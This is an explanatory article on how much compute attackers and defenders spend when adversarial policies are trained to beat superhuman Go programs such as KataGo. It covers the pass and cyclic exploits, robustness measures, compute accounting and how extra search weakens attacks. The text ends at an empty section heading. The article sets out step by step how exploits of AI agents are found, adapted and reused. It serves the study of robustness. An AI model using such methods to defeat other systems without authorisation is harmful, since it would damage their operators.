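# Compute scaling of attack and defense in adversarially trained game agents

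## What is being attacked, and how?

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program trained only to beat one particular opponent, and it need not play well against others. The best-known examples come from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that play at roughly a beginner's level but win more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human.

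Finding such an exploit takes computing power, and so does every defense against it. Research on compute scaling in this setting is about how much more computing power an attacker needs when the defender uses more, whether to search longer before each move, run a larger network, or train against known exploits. The program under attack is the *victim*, and the program trained to beat it is the *adversary*.

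In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19×19 grid, or passing. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent removes the group from the board by filling all of them. Two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points they occupy or surround, White adds a bonus for moving second, and the higher total wins.

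### Equilibrium and exploitability

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A win scores +1 and a loss scores −1. A *policy* $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives player $i$ a probability for each move in each position, and $v_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is player $i$'s average score when the players use these policies. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their average score by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy for player $i$ earns an average score of at least $v_i^*$, the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to play each shape with probability 1/3, and the value is 0.

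Any other policy has opponents that can push it below that value. The opponent that pushes it furthest is its *best response*, $b(\pi_i)$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall as

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

and define exploitability as the average of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Because $v_1^* = -v_2^*$, the two game values cancel in the sum, which leaves

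$$\text{exploitability} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) + v_2(\pi_2, b(\pi_2))\big].$$

Exploitability is the average winnings of a best responder who plays once in each seat, so computing it doesn't require knowing the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

One does need the best response, and computing it exactly requires traversing the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for a limited form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$.

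Exploitability has another drawback, which faster computers would not fix. A strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that resigns on move one are both maximally exploitable, although the first is the better player. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training it takes to approximate a best response.

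The approximation works because a fixed opponent is just part of the environment, so the other player faces a single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can be applied to. The trained adversary can't do better than the true best response, so its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. That bound can be loose, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the victim is safe. In small games, where the exact value can be computed, the learned responders of Timbers and colleagues recovered between 86% and 97% of it when they used a neural network. In a much larger poker variant, they recovered 69% against a policy that calls every bet.

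### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

KataGo descends from AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Agents in this family have a neural network with two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

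An agent can play straight from the policy head. It plays much better if it first runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it, then adds that position and has the network evaluate it. On the way down, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, sets out for KataGo, the search picks the move $c$ with the highest

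$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}.$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average evaluation of everything found so far beneath that move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier walks that went through it. The first term favours moves with high evaluations so far, and the second favours moves that few walks have gone through, in proportion to $P(c)$. After the last walk, the agent chooses its move according to how many walks went through each candidate.

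Search can correct the network, but the policy head strongly influences where it looks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 walks have passed through a position, 99 of them down move A ($V=0.60$, $P=0.70$) and one down move B ($V=0.40$, $P=0.06$). A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.73, so the search tries B next. If B's prior probability were only 0.001, B would score 0.41, and if the averages didn't change, the search wouldn't return to it until about 135,000 walks had passed through the position.

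The Go studies count these steps as *visits* per move, the usual unit of play-time compute. One visit per move means no search.

The agent trains by self-play, playing both sides of millions of games. The policy head learns to imitate the result of the search, which is usually better than the policy head's initial output, and the value head learns to predict who won. The improved network then guides the next round of search. Because the agent trains only on positions it reaches against itself, it tends to fix the weaknesses that its own style of play exposes and gets little or no training on the rest. Millions of games therefore don't guarantee that it will be hard to exploit, even though idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which can't be exploited.

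### KataGo

Wu released KataGo in 2019 as an open-source Go program that learns by starting from random play, without human games. His first main run took 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors and used about a fiftieth of the compute used to train ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Volunteers have since contributed computing power to a much longer run. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the attacks began. Its developers publish networks from throughout its training, which helps attackers.

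The amount of search needed for superhuman play depends on the network. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest well-tested network of 2022, which they call Latest. They rate it at about 2738 Elo without search, the level of a weak professional. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.) They consider it superhuman above 128 visits and put it near 4500 at 512 visits, more than 600 points above the best human at the time. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the December 2023 network plays at 3951 Elo with 64 visits, slightly above the highest rating any human had reached.

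Those estimates chain together the results of matches between programs and assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The attacks violate that assumption, so "superhuman" here means superhuman against opponents playing ordinary Go.

### The attack, step by step

The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player, and its advantages come from how it trains.

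The attack assumes that the victim is frozen, so its weights stay the same throughout, as they would in a shipped product. It also assumes *gray-box access*, which means the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't see the weights or compute gradients through them. Anybody can download KataGo's weights, so Wang and colleagues give their attacker less access than a real one would have. The gray-box assumption fits any system that an attacker can run but not inspect.

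The adversary starts as a small network with random weights. It has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and one evaluation takes about 2% as much arithmetic. It learns by *victim-play*, in which it plays many games against the frozen victim and trains only on positions where it was its turn to move. It leaves out the victim's turns because training on them would teach it to imitate KataGo.

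The search must also change. In self-play, an agent can reasonably predict its opponent's replies from its own policy head because the opponent is a copy of itself, but those predictions would be badly wrong against KataGo. *Adversarial MCTS* (A-MCTS) therefore uses the normal selection rule only at positions where the adversary is to move. When the victim is to move, it samples a reply from the policy head of the victim's network. The adversary uses 600 visits per move. The basic form of A-MCTS models the victim as playing without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. Variants that use more compute also model the victim's search.

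A random network loses every game to KataGo, and a player that always loses has little to learn from. KataGo's training method eases this by having the network also predict details such as who ends up owning each point of the board, so it can learn even from lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum for the stronger of their two adversaries. They began with a very early KataGo network playing without search and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. After reaching Latest, the eleventh network in the sequence, they raised the win threshold to 75% and increased the victim's search in steps, mostly doublings, up to 131,072 visits. The last steps take a lot of compute because the attacker has to run the victim to play against it, and the compute per training game rises in proportion to the victim's visits.

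Wang and colleagues judge an attack by its win rate and by the training and playing time it uses. If they considered only win rate, an ordinary Go program trained for longer than KataGo was could count as an attack.

### Two exploits

The first adversary trained this way learned the *pass attack*. The adversary fences off a small corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it lets KataGo take. KataGo could easily capture these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer Go, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary therefore scores its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the much larger empty area that borders the adversary's stray stones.

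Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them before counting. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss was still not a mere technicality, because KataGo was playing under the rules it had trained on, with its optional human-style settings switched off. KataGo's predictions also point to a real misjudgment. After its final move in a sample of 250 games, its value head gave it a winning chance above 99.5% and predicted a lead of about 135 points on average. KataGo won 1.2% of those games.

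The weakness is shallow, though. The project page *Pass attack* notes that the exploit stops working once the victim uses even a small amount of search. It also yields to a hand-written patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it has any legal move left outside its own secure territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games of a test against the patched program. (The patch had a hole of its own. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and there a player ought to pass. A later adversary learned to set them up.)

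Repeating the whole procedure against the patched KataGo produced the *cyclic attack*, the subject of most later work. It runs as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and in doing so joins its own stones into a large ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, over a hundred moves or more.
4. The ring runs out of liberties and the adversary captures all of it.

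KataGo could save itself for most of that time. Tseng and colleagues point out that the group inside the ring has few liberties and that an amateur would capture it before losing the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues annotate, the small group appears at move 20, the encirclement begins at move 74, and the ring can still escape until move 189. KataGo's value head typically estimates a winning chance above 99% for most of such a game, then the estimate collapses, often a single move before the capture. Wu suggests that these networks misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal play.

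Results are lopsided because so much of the board depends on the ring. The project page *Cyclic attack* lists ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

People can also learn the adversary's strategy. A Go expert among the authors studied its games and then won 14 of 15 without computer help against the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server, a KataGo program unconnected to the team. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

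### Why losing to beginners matters

These adversaries beat KataGo but lose to nearly everybody else, which is evidence that they are not better at Go than KataGo. One of the authors, a novice, beat both. A public bot running the cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games on KGS and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The test is flawed because the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it was playing a human. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the human would have helped much, since their adversaries transfer poorly even between different versions of KataGo.

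The results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and people far below professional level beat the adversary. This *non-transitivity* marks the adversary's wins as exploits, because a better player would also beat the players KataGo beats.

Earlier theory gave some reason to expect few such loops among the strongest players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argued that games like Go and chess are shaped like a top, with many rock-paper-scissors relations at middling skill and fewer as players improve. *JiangJun* (2023) found that non-transitivity was strongest in the middle of the rating range in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess from an online platform. Yet KataGo, which is among the strongest Go players, loses to a novice-level program. These findings may be compatible, because people who play on a public site meet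 many opponents and learn to cope with all of them, so their records would hardly contain a player who had prepared for only one fixed opponent.

### What the defender can buy

A few lines of code fixed the pass exploit because someone could state the mistake as a rule. Defending against the cyclic attack takes compute, and the defender's three main options are more search, a larger network and adversarial training. More search adds computation to every move of every game. A larger network takes more compute to train and to run on each visit; KataGo's 40-block network needs about 48 times the arithmetic of its 6-block one. Adversarial training, in which the victim practises against known exploits, takes compute before deployment, and again if a new exploit turns up. More search and a larger network also directly increase the compute the attacker needs, since the attacker has to run the victim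 through every training game.

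## How is the cost of an exploit measured?

Comparing these defenses requires a measure of how hard a victim is to exploit. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness rather than exploitability, which can count an obscure weakness as much as a glaring one.

### Three kinds of robustness

A Go program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill couldn't turn its losses into wins by taking over some of its moves. An all-knowing observer decides when the person takes over, because people choosing the moments themselves would need to foresee the program's blunders or outplay it throughout. The person still has to find the better moves without hindsight, consistently and on purpose. The "on purpose" condition rules out lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which wastes moves in ordinary games but may deprive an adversary of stones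 it needs later.

None of the programs Tseng and colleagues tested is human-robust, because an amateur who took over could almost always fend off the attacks. The definition helps separate exploits from ordinary defeats, but it doesn't involve compute.

*Training-compute robustness* does. It is the least compute with which anyone could train an adversary that beats the victim at a stated rate. Let $\pi$ be a victim that uses a fixed amount $I$ of compute per move. Its $p$-level training-compute robustness is

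$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{C(\tau) : \pi_\tau \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games, using at most } I \text{ per move}\big\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a way of training an adversary (an algorithm and its settings), $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of ways under consideration, $\pi_\tau$ is the resulting adversary and $C(\tau)$ is the compute used to train it. An adversary that wins 97% of its games meets the 3% level. As $p$ falls, the level gets harder to meet, so $R_p$ can only rise or stay the same. Dividing $R_p$ by the compute used to train the victim gives the *relative* training-compute robustness, which has no unit.

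The limit $I$ stops the attacker from winning just by searching more than the victim. The Go adversaries use 600 visits per move, but only about half of those run the victim's large network. The other half run the adversary's own network, which takes about 2% as much compute per visit, so the total works out to roughly 306 of the victim's visits. That is within the limit for a victim with 512 visits, but not for one with 16. Wins against victims that barely search are therefore weak evidence about $R_p$ as defined.

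*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim gets more compute per move. For a set of adversaries, it is the slowest of these rates. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues play the victim against a copy of itself, keeping the copy's search fixed while the victim's grows. The victim lacks this robustness if its win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary than against the copy.

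Training-compute robustness is a price the attacker pays before play begins, and it is where most of the accounting trouble lies.

### Why an experiment gives only an upper bound

$R_p$ is a minimum over every training method in $\mathcal{T}$, but an experiment tries only a few of them. If a run reaches the target win rate, $R_p$ is at most that run's cost, but if it fails, a different method might still have succeeded at a lower cost.

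An attacker could meet the 50% level without finding any exploit by repeating the victim's training from scratch, because a victim playing against its own copy wins half the time. The relative 50% level therefore can't exceed 1. With *white-box access*, meaning access to the victim's weights, the attacker can copy the victim without training anything, and the 50% level drops to zero. This is one reason to define the measure for gray-box attackers, even though KataGo's weights are public.

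Neither result applies to an attacker who wants to win much more than half the time. A copy of KataGo won't beat KataGo in 97% of games, and a program that did so by playing better Go might take far more compute to train than KataGo did. Copying the weights may not give the attacker a useful start either. When Tseng and colleagues started training an adversary from the victim's weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other runs had clearly improved.

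Ordinary Go programs provide further upper bounds. The most heavily defended victim in the study, which went through nine rounds of adversarial training, took 28,296 V100 GPU-days to train. (A V100 GPU-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip.) The undefended 2022 network it started from took 77% as much compute and beats it in 66% of games when both use 4,096 visits. An adversary that needed that much compute and won about that often would hardly count as an exploit. The adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against this victim took between 5% and 26% as much compute as the victim did.

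Saved versions from a single training run show how loose a bound can be. Wang and colleagues report that their cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At the same level of search, a version saved at 1,206 GPU-days already won 94%, so the last thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points. A version saved at 750 GPU-days won 64.6%, which makes 750 a tighter bound on the compute needed to win 50% of games.

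Separate runs can differ even more. Tseng and colleagues used 1,098 GPU-days to adapt an existing adversary to KataGo's December 2023 network. They later used 293 to adapt the same adversary to the May 2024 network. The second run's adversary also did better against the December network, winning 35% of games compared with 27% for the first run's when the victim used 65,536 visits. They suspect that the longer run had an inefficient curriculum and happened on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

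The amount of compute an exploit appears to need also depends on the attack's training settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test outside Go in which six defended agents each faced 432 versions of one learned attack, all with different training settings. The most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little from one agent to the next. An attacker who reuses settings that worked on an earlier victim may therefore use more compute than necessary or fail, which makes the new defense look better than it is. A Go attack can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days per run, so a search over 432 settings would require a very large amount of compute.

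The compute used for different exploits is also comparable only at the same win rate and the same amount of victim search. The original cyclic adversary used 10% as much compute as its victim's training, and its successor of May 2023, which faced a network trained on cyclic positions, used 13%. At 4,096 visits, the original won 97% of games and the successor won 47%, so training on cyclic positions helped the defender more than the rise from 10% to 13% shows.

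### How 14% became 10%

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on four kinds of chip for a total of about 933 days of chip time. They converted this to V100 GPU-days by measuring how fast each kind of chip generated games, since generating games uses most of the compute. The conversion depends on the software as well as the chip. Tseng and colleagues count a day on an H100, a much newer chip, as only about 0.63 V100 GPU-days (calculated from their conversion rates), because they hadn't tuned their setup for the H100.

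They also correct some of their figures for mistakes. One run took 703 GPU-days because it played too few games at once, but they report 238, their estimate for the same run with a better setting. This makes sense if the aim is to find the least compute needed, but the reported figure is lower than the compute they used.

The compute used to train KataGo is harder to establish, because volunteers trained its later networks on whatever hardware they had. Both teams extrapolated from the last run on dedicated machines, which lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, according to the KataGo project's history. That run took 6,730 V100 GPU-days and brought KataGo's training data to 1.23 billion rows, each a training example from a game. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on 2.90 billion rows. They assumed that the later rows took at least as much compute on average as the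 earlier ones, and scaled the figure up in proportion to about 15,900 GPU-days. Because they meant this as a lower bound, they reported that the adversary had used less than 14% of KataGo's compute.

The assumption was cautious, because the dedicated run had begun with small networks that are cheap to run, and the volunteers' run used more search per move. Tseng and colleagues allowed for both. They looked only at the last 118.5 days of the dedicated run, when it was using large networks. That stretch cost 5,451 GPU-days and produced 761 million rows, or about 7.165 GPU-days per million. They then multiplied by 1.25 for the extra search. Applied to the 1,669 million rows that the volunteers had added, this gives

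$$6730 + 1669.4 \times 1.25 \times 7.165 \approx 21{,}680.$$

Their published figure is 21,681 GPU-days, and the adversary's share of it is 10%. The adversary and its cost hadn't changed.

The factor of 1.25 is rough. KataGo's self-play mixes full searches, which produce the best training data, with quick searches, which finish games faster. The quick searches grew from 200 visits to 250, which matches the factor, but the full ones grew from 1,000 to 1,500. A factor of 1.5 would put KataGo's compute near 24,700 GPU-days and the adversary's share at 9% (arithmetic). KataGo also stores and reuses network evaluations, which typically saves 20% to 50% of a search's compute. If the volunteers' run saved more this way than the earlier run, these estimates of KataGo's compute could be too high.

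Counting games instead of compute would change the comparison far more. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Its games took more compute than KataGo's because the victim searched so heavily in the later ones.

### Which compute to count

Most later adversaries are trained from an earlier one, which is called a *warm start*. Their compute can be reported as a total that includes the earlier model, or as only the amount added. Tseng and colleagues list totals. The two figures differ most for a victim they built themselves, which uses a transformer in place of KataGo's usual network design and took only 563 GPU-days to train. Adapting the original cyclic adversary to this victim took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the victim's training compute (calculated from the listed figures). The total of 2,632 GPU-days, or 467%, seems to suggest a very robust victim,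 but it includes 2,223 GPU-days spent on the original adversary long before this victim existed.

The total compute is a loose upper bound on what an attacker starting from nothing would need, since they needn't repeat every step that led to the exploit. The added compute applies to an attacker who already has the earlier adversary.

The defender's side involves a similar choice, as the May 2024 adversary shows. It won 75% of games against that month's KataGo network at 4,096 visits. It took 3,671 GPU-days in total: 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary, 1,155 to adapt it to the May 2023 network, and 293 to adapt it again to the May 2024 network. The two adaptations therefore added 1,448 GPU-days to the original attack.

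KataGo had used 23,099 GPU-days of training by December 2022, when its developers began starting some self-play games from cyclic positions. It used another 18,412 by May 2024, for a total of 41,511. Games started from cyclic positions made up 0.08% of self-play at first and a few tenths of a percent later. If their share was between 0.08% and 0.3%, and if they took as much compute as other games, they used about 15 to 55 GPU-days. The ratios below are calculated from these figures.

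| Attacker's GPU-days | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's cost relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|
| 3,671 (total) | 41,511 (all training) | 9% |
| 1,448 (added since the original attack) | 18,412 (all training since December 2022) | 8% |
| 1,448 (added since the original attack) | 15 to 55 (games from known exploits) | 26 to 98 times |

The 9% figure compares the compute needed to break KataGo with the compute needed to build it, both starting from scratch. The 8% figure is more relevant to whether an attacker can keep up with a developer who continues training. However, most of that training was ordinary self-play, which the developers would have wanted anyway to make KataGo stronger.

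Only the bottom row compares the compute each side used on the exploit itself, and there the attacker used far more. The row understates the compute that defense requires, for two reasons. The developers took their positions from attacks that other people had already found, so the compute used to find those attacks is missing. And the 15 to 55 GPU-days protected the network only against older attacks. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the new adversary, and how much compute a secure network would have needed is unknown.

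The figure of 41,511 does not match Tseng and colleagues' formula, which gives about 38,340 for the amount of training data they report for that network. Using 38,340 would change the two percentages to about 10% each and make the bottom row slightly more lopsided.

Each of these ratios applies to a particular network. Training has continued since, and in April 2026 the KataGo volunteers began using a new, larger network for self-play. A ratio for today's KataGo would therefore need a new denominator and a new attack.

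### Finding an exploit and using it again

The figures so far count the compute used to discover an exploit. Reusing it against the same frozen victim requires only the compute to play the games, with no further training. Dividing the cyclic adversary's 2,223 GPU-days by a thousand wins gives 2.2 GPU-days per win, and dividing by a million wins gives about three minutes of V100 time per win.

Training-compute robustness does not account for attackers who download an adversary someone else trained. If $\mathcal{T}$ included that option, $R_p$ would be zero for every victim with a published exploit. The measure is therefore informative about the first attacker, and about later ones only if the first keeps the adversary private.

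An attack can also be reused against other victims, with mixed success. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People do better with the same cyclic attack because they can adapt it. Players outside the team have used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

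The effort a person needs to reuse an exploit can be measured in study and failed attempts. The Go expert on Tseng and colleagues' team tried to copy several of their adversaries by hand against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack that had taken 1,098 GPU-days to adapt, with the victim at 512 visits. He copied the one that had taken 293 GPU-days on his third attempt, with the victim at 4,096 visits. He also copied an unrelated exploit, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, but only when the victim didn't search. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. These cases are too few to show a reliable pattern, but an exploit that takes a lot of compute to find isn't necessarily hard for a person to copy, and one that takes little compute to find may be hard to copy.

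An attacker can reuse a trained adversary with little extra compute only while the victim stays the same. After KataGo's developers added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against that network to 3% against the May 2024 network. The attacker then has to train again, and the relevant figure is the additional compute used from a warm start.

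## How much does more search protect the defender?

A defender can make a program search longer by changing one setting, without retraining, but every move then takes more time. Wang and colleagues note that ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, 65,536 visits work out to about 24 seconds and 4,096 to about 1.5 seconds.

Both Go teams froze the victim and the adversary, then repeated their matches with more visits for the victim while keeping the adversary at 600 visits per move. The adversary's win rate fell in every case, but by very different amounts.

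### Win rates and slopes

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing these drops. When an adversary's win rate drops from 97% to 87%, the victim wins about four times as often as before. A drop from 55% to 45% is also ten points, but the victim wins only about a fifth more often. The odds, meaning wins divided by losses, capture this difference. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds, so a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ Elo.

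Suppose the adversary wins a share $p_1$ of its games when the victim uses $n_1$ visits, and a share $p_2$ when the victim uses $n_2$. For each doubling of the victim's visits, the adversary then loses

$$\frac{400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\dfrac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}\right)}{\log_2(n_2/n_1)}\ \text{Elo}.$$

At 120 Elo per doubling, the adversary's odds halve every time the victim's search doubles. (Dividing the Elo figure by 174 gives the change in natural log-odds.)

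The adversary trained against KataGo's December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 victim visits and 27% at 65,536. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 takes four doublings, so the slope (arithmetic) is

$$\frac{400\,\log_{10}\!\left(\dfrac{0.65/0.35}{0.27/0.73}\right)}{4}=\frac{400\,\log_{10}(5.02)}{4}=\frac{280}{4}=70\ \text{Elo per doubling}.$$

The table applies the same arithmetic to each pair of measurements. The rows for the 2022 and May 2023 networks come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The victim *v9* went through nine rounds of adversarial training, and *a9* is the last adversary from that process. Tseng and colleagues trained the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary separately to attack v9, without using the victims from earlier rounds. All seven adversaries use some form of the cyclic attack.

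| Victim | Adversary | Win rate with less victim search | Win rate with more victim search | Elo lost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original cyclic adversary | 97.3% at 4,096 visits (1,000 games) | 72% at 10 million (50 games) | 41 |
| May 2023 network | Adversary retrained for it | 47% at 4,096 (400 games) | 17.5% at 100,000 (40 games) | 54 |
| December 2023 network | Adversary retrained for it | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
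| May 2024 network | Adversary retrained for it | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| v9 | a9 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| v9 | Atari-adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| v9 | Stall-adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

More search helps the victim slowly against five of these attacks. Sixteen times as much search roughly halves a9's odds against v9, and a9 still wins 42% of games. More search helps much more against the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary. Eight times as much search cuts the atari-adversary's odds by a factor of about 100, and at 8,192 visits it wins no games.

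The slow decline appears at lower visit counts too. Tseng and colleagues also played a9 against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. a9 won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, which works out to a loss of 54 Elo per doubling of visits.

### How precise are the slopes?

Tseng and colleagues don't report how many games these win rates are based on, but they say that another of their results, a 0% win rate, comes from 200 games. If each of these win rates also came from 200 games, the calculated 95% intervals would be about ±18 Elo for the three slopes between 30 and 70, and about ±46 Elo for the two steep ones. The difference between 30 and 37 could then be due to chance, but the gap between the slow and steep groups would still be far too large for chance to explain.

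The May 2023 slope is the least certain in the table. The adversary won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 32%. Even if the 47% at 4,096 visits is exact, the slope could be anywhere from 24 to 84 Elo per doubling.

The ten-million-visit test also has only 50 games, of which the adversary won 36. If the 97.3% win rate is treated as exact, the slope is between about 31 and 50 Elo per doubling. Wang and colleagues also played 50 games at one million visits, where the adversary won 82%. The adversary's advantage appears to shrink more slowly over the last tenfold increase in visits, at 30 Elo per doubling compared with 45 before it, but the difference between 41 wins and 36 could easily be due to chance.

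To finish the games in reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the victim's ten-million-visit search on 1,024 parallel threads and its one-million-visit search on 10. Most other tests used a single thread. Parallel search is weaker for the same number of visits, because each thread has to choose its next path down the tree before the other threads' results are available. Ten million visits on one thread would presumably have protected the victim better than the 72% figure suggests.

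It is hard to say how much better the victim would have done with fewer threads. KataGo's benchmarks suggest a loss of about 2 Elo per extra thread above 5,000 visits, and Tseng and colleagues use that rule to subtract 126 Elo from a victim running on 64 threads. Applied to 1,024 threads, it would subtract more than 2,000 Elo, but that extrapolates a rough rule very far. If the threads instead wasted seven-eighths of the visits, the victim's search would have doubled about eight times rather than eleven, and the slope would be 56 rather than 41 (arithmetic), which is still in the slow group.

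Even at face value, ten million visits is far more search than strong play requires. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 when it won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team beat both KataGo and Leela Zero by hand when each used 100,000 visits.

A slope drawn through two points can't show a bend between or beyond them. An attack might keep working over many doublings and then fail suddenly once the victim searches deep enough to detect it. The table doesn't rule this out for any of the five slow attacks.

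### Compared with playing a copy of itself

More search makes a Go program stronger against any opponent, so the slopes have to be compared with a baseline. Tseng and colleagues use the victim's results against a fixed-search copy of itself as that baseline. On their plot, the curves for the strongest adversaries stay above the curve for the copy, so the victim needs more search to beat them than to beat the copy. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their defended victims has strong inference-compute robustness against the strongest adversaries.

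Whether an adversary lies above that curve depends partly on how much search the copy gets. The slope is a cleaner comparison, and published Elo ratings allow a rough estimate of it for ordinary play:

- Wang and colleagues rate the 2022 network at 512 visits about 1,762 Elo above the same network without search, or 196 per doubling.
- For an older KataGo network, they extrapolate a gain of about 834 Elo between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, or 148 per doubling.
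- Tseng and colleagues rate their transformer victim at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536, a gain of 111 for one doubling.

The gain per doubling seems to shrink as search grows, although the figures come from three different networks. The ratings also come from tournaments among several programs, not only from games between copies. A reasonable guess is 110 to 150 Elo per doubling from 4,096 to 65,536 visits.

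At that rate, a victim that starts evenly matched with its copy would win 93% to 97% of games after a sixteenfold increase in its search (arithmetic). The same increase raised v9's win rate against a9 from 41% to 58%. So extra search helps against a9, but perhaps a quarter as much, in Elo per doubling, as it would against an ordinary opponent of similar strength.

The atari-adversary and the stall-adversary lose 268 and 304 Elo per doubling of the victim's visits between 512 and 4,096, more than the about 200 Elo the victim gains per doubling in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues accordingly describe their defenses as fairly inference-compute-robust against some adversaries, including the atari-adversary. But how much search protects v9 depends on the adversary that loses Elo most slowly, which is a9.

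### Exploits that a little search stops

Some exploits fail at far fewer than 4,096 visits. The pass-adversary, using 200 visits per move, won all 160 of its games against the 2022 network when the network played without search, but only 15.3% when the network used 8 visits. Wang and colleagues raised that figure to 87.8% by giving the adversary a search that takes more compute and simulates the victim's own search. When the victim used 16 visits, the win rate fell to 8%. These win rates imply that the adversary lost about 770 Elo when the victim's visits doubled.

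KataGo without search can lose to players much cruder than a trained adversary. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as possible, and it won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network. An earlier KataGo network, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to this program and to another that plays uniformly random moves. None of these simple attacks worked well once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits. Even without search, the earlier network with the patch against premature passing lost only to an opponent that mirrored its moves.

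The gift-adversary, which tricks the December 2023 network into giving away two stones, remains effective against somewhat more search. It wins 91% of games at 512 visits, and its win rate drops sharply after 1,024. Since that network is already superhuman at 64 visits, a test at 512 could easily give the impression that search doesn't protect against the exploit.

Search also helps defenders that adversarial training has only partly protected. At the end of its training, v9 beat a8, the adversary it was training against, in 74% of games at 8 visits and about 97% at 300. These win rates imply that a8 loses about 80 Elo per doubling of visits. Without search, the May 2023 network, which was trained on cyclic positions, still lost 119 of 2,050 games to the original cyclic adversary. With 32 visits, it lost none of 50.

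### When the attacker trains against more search

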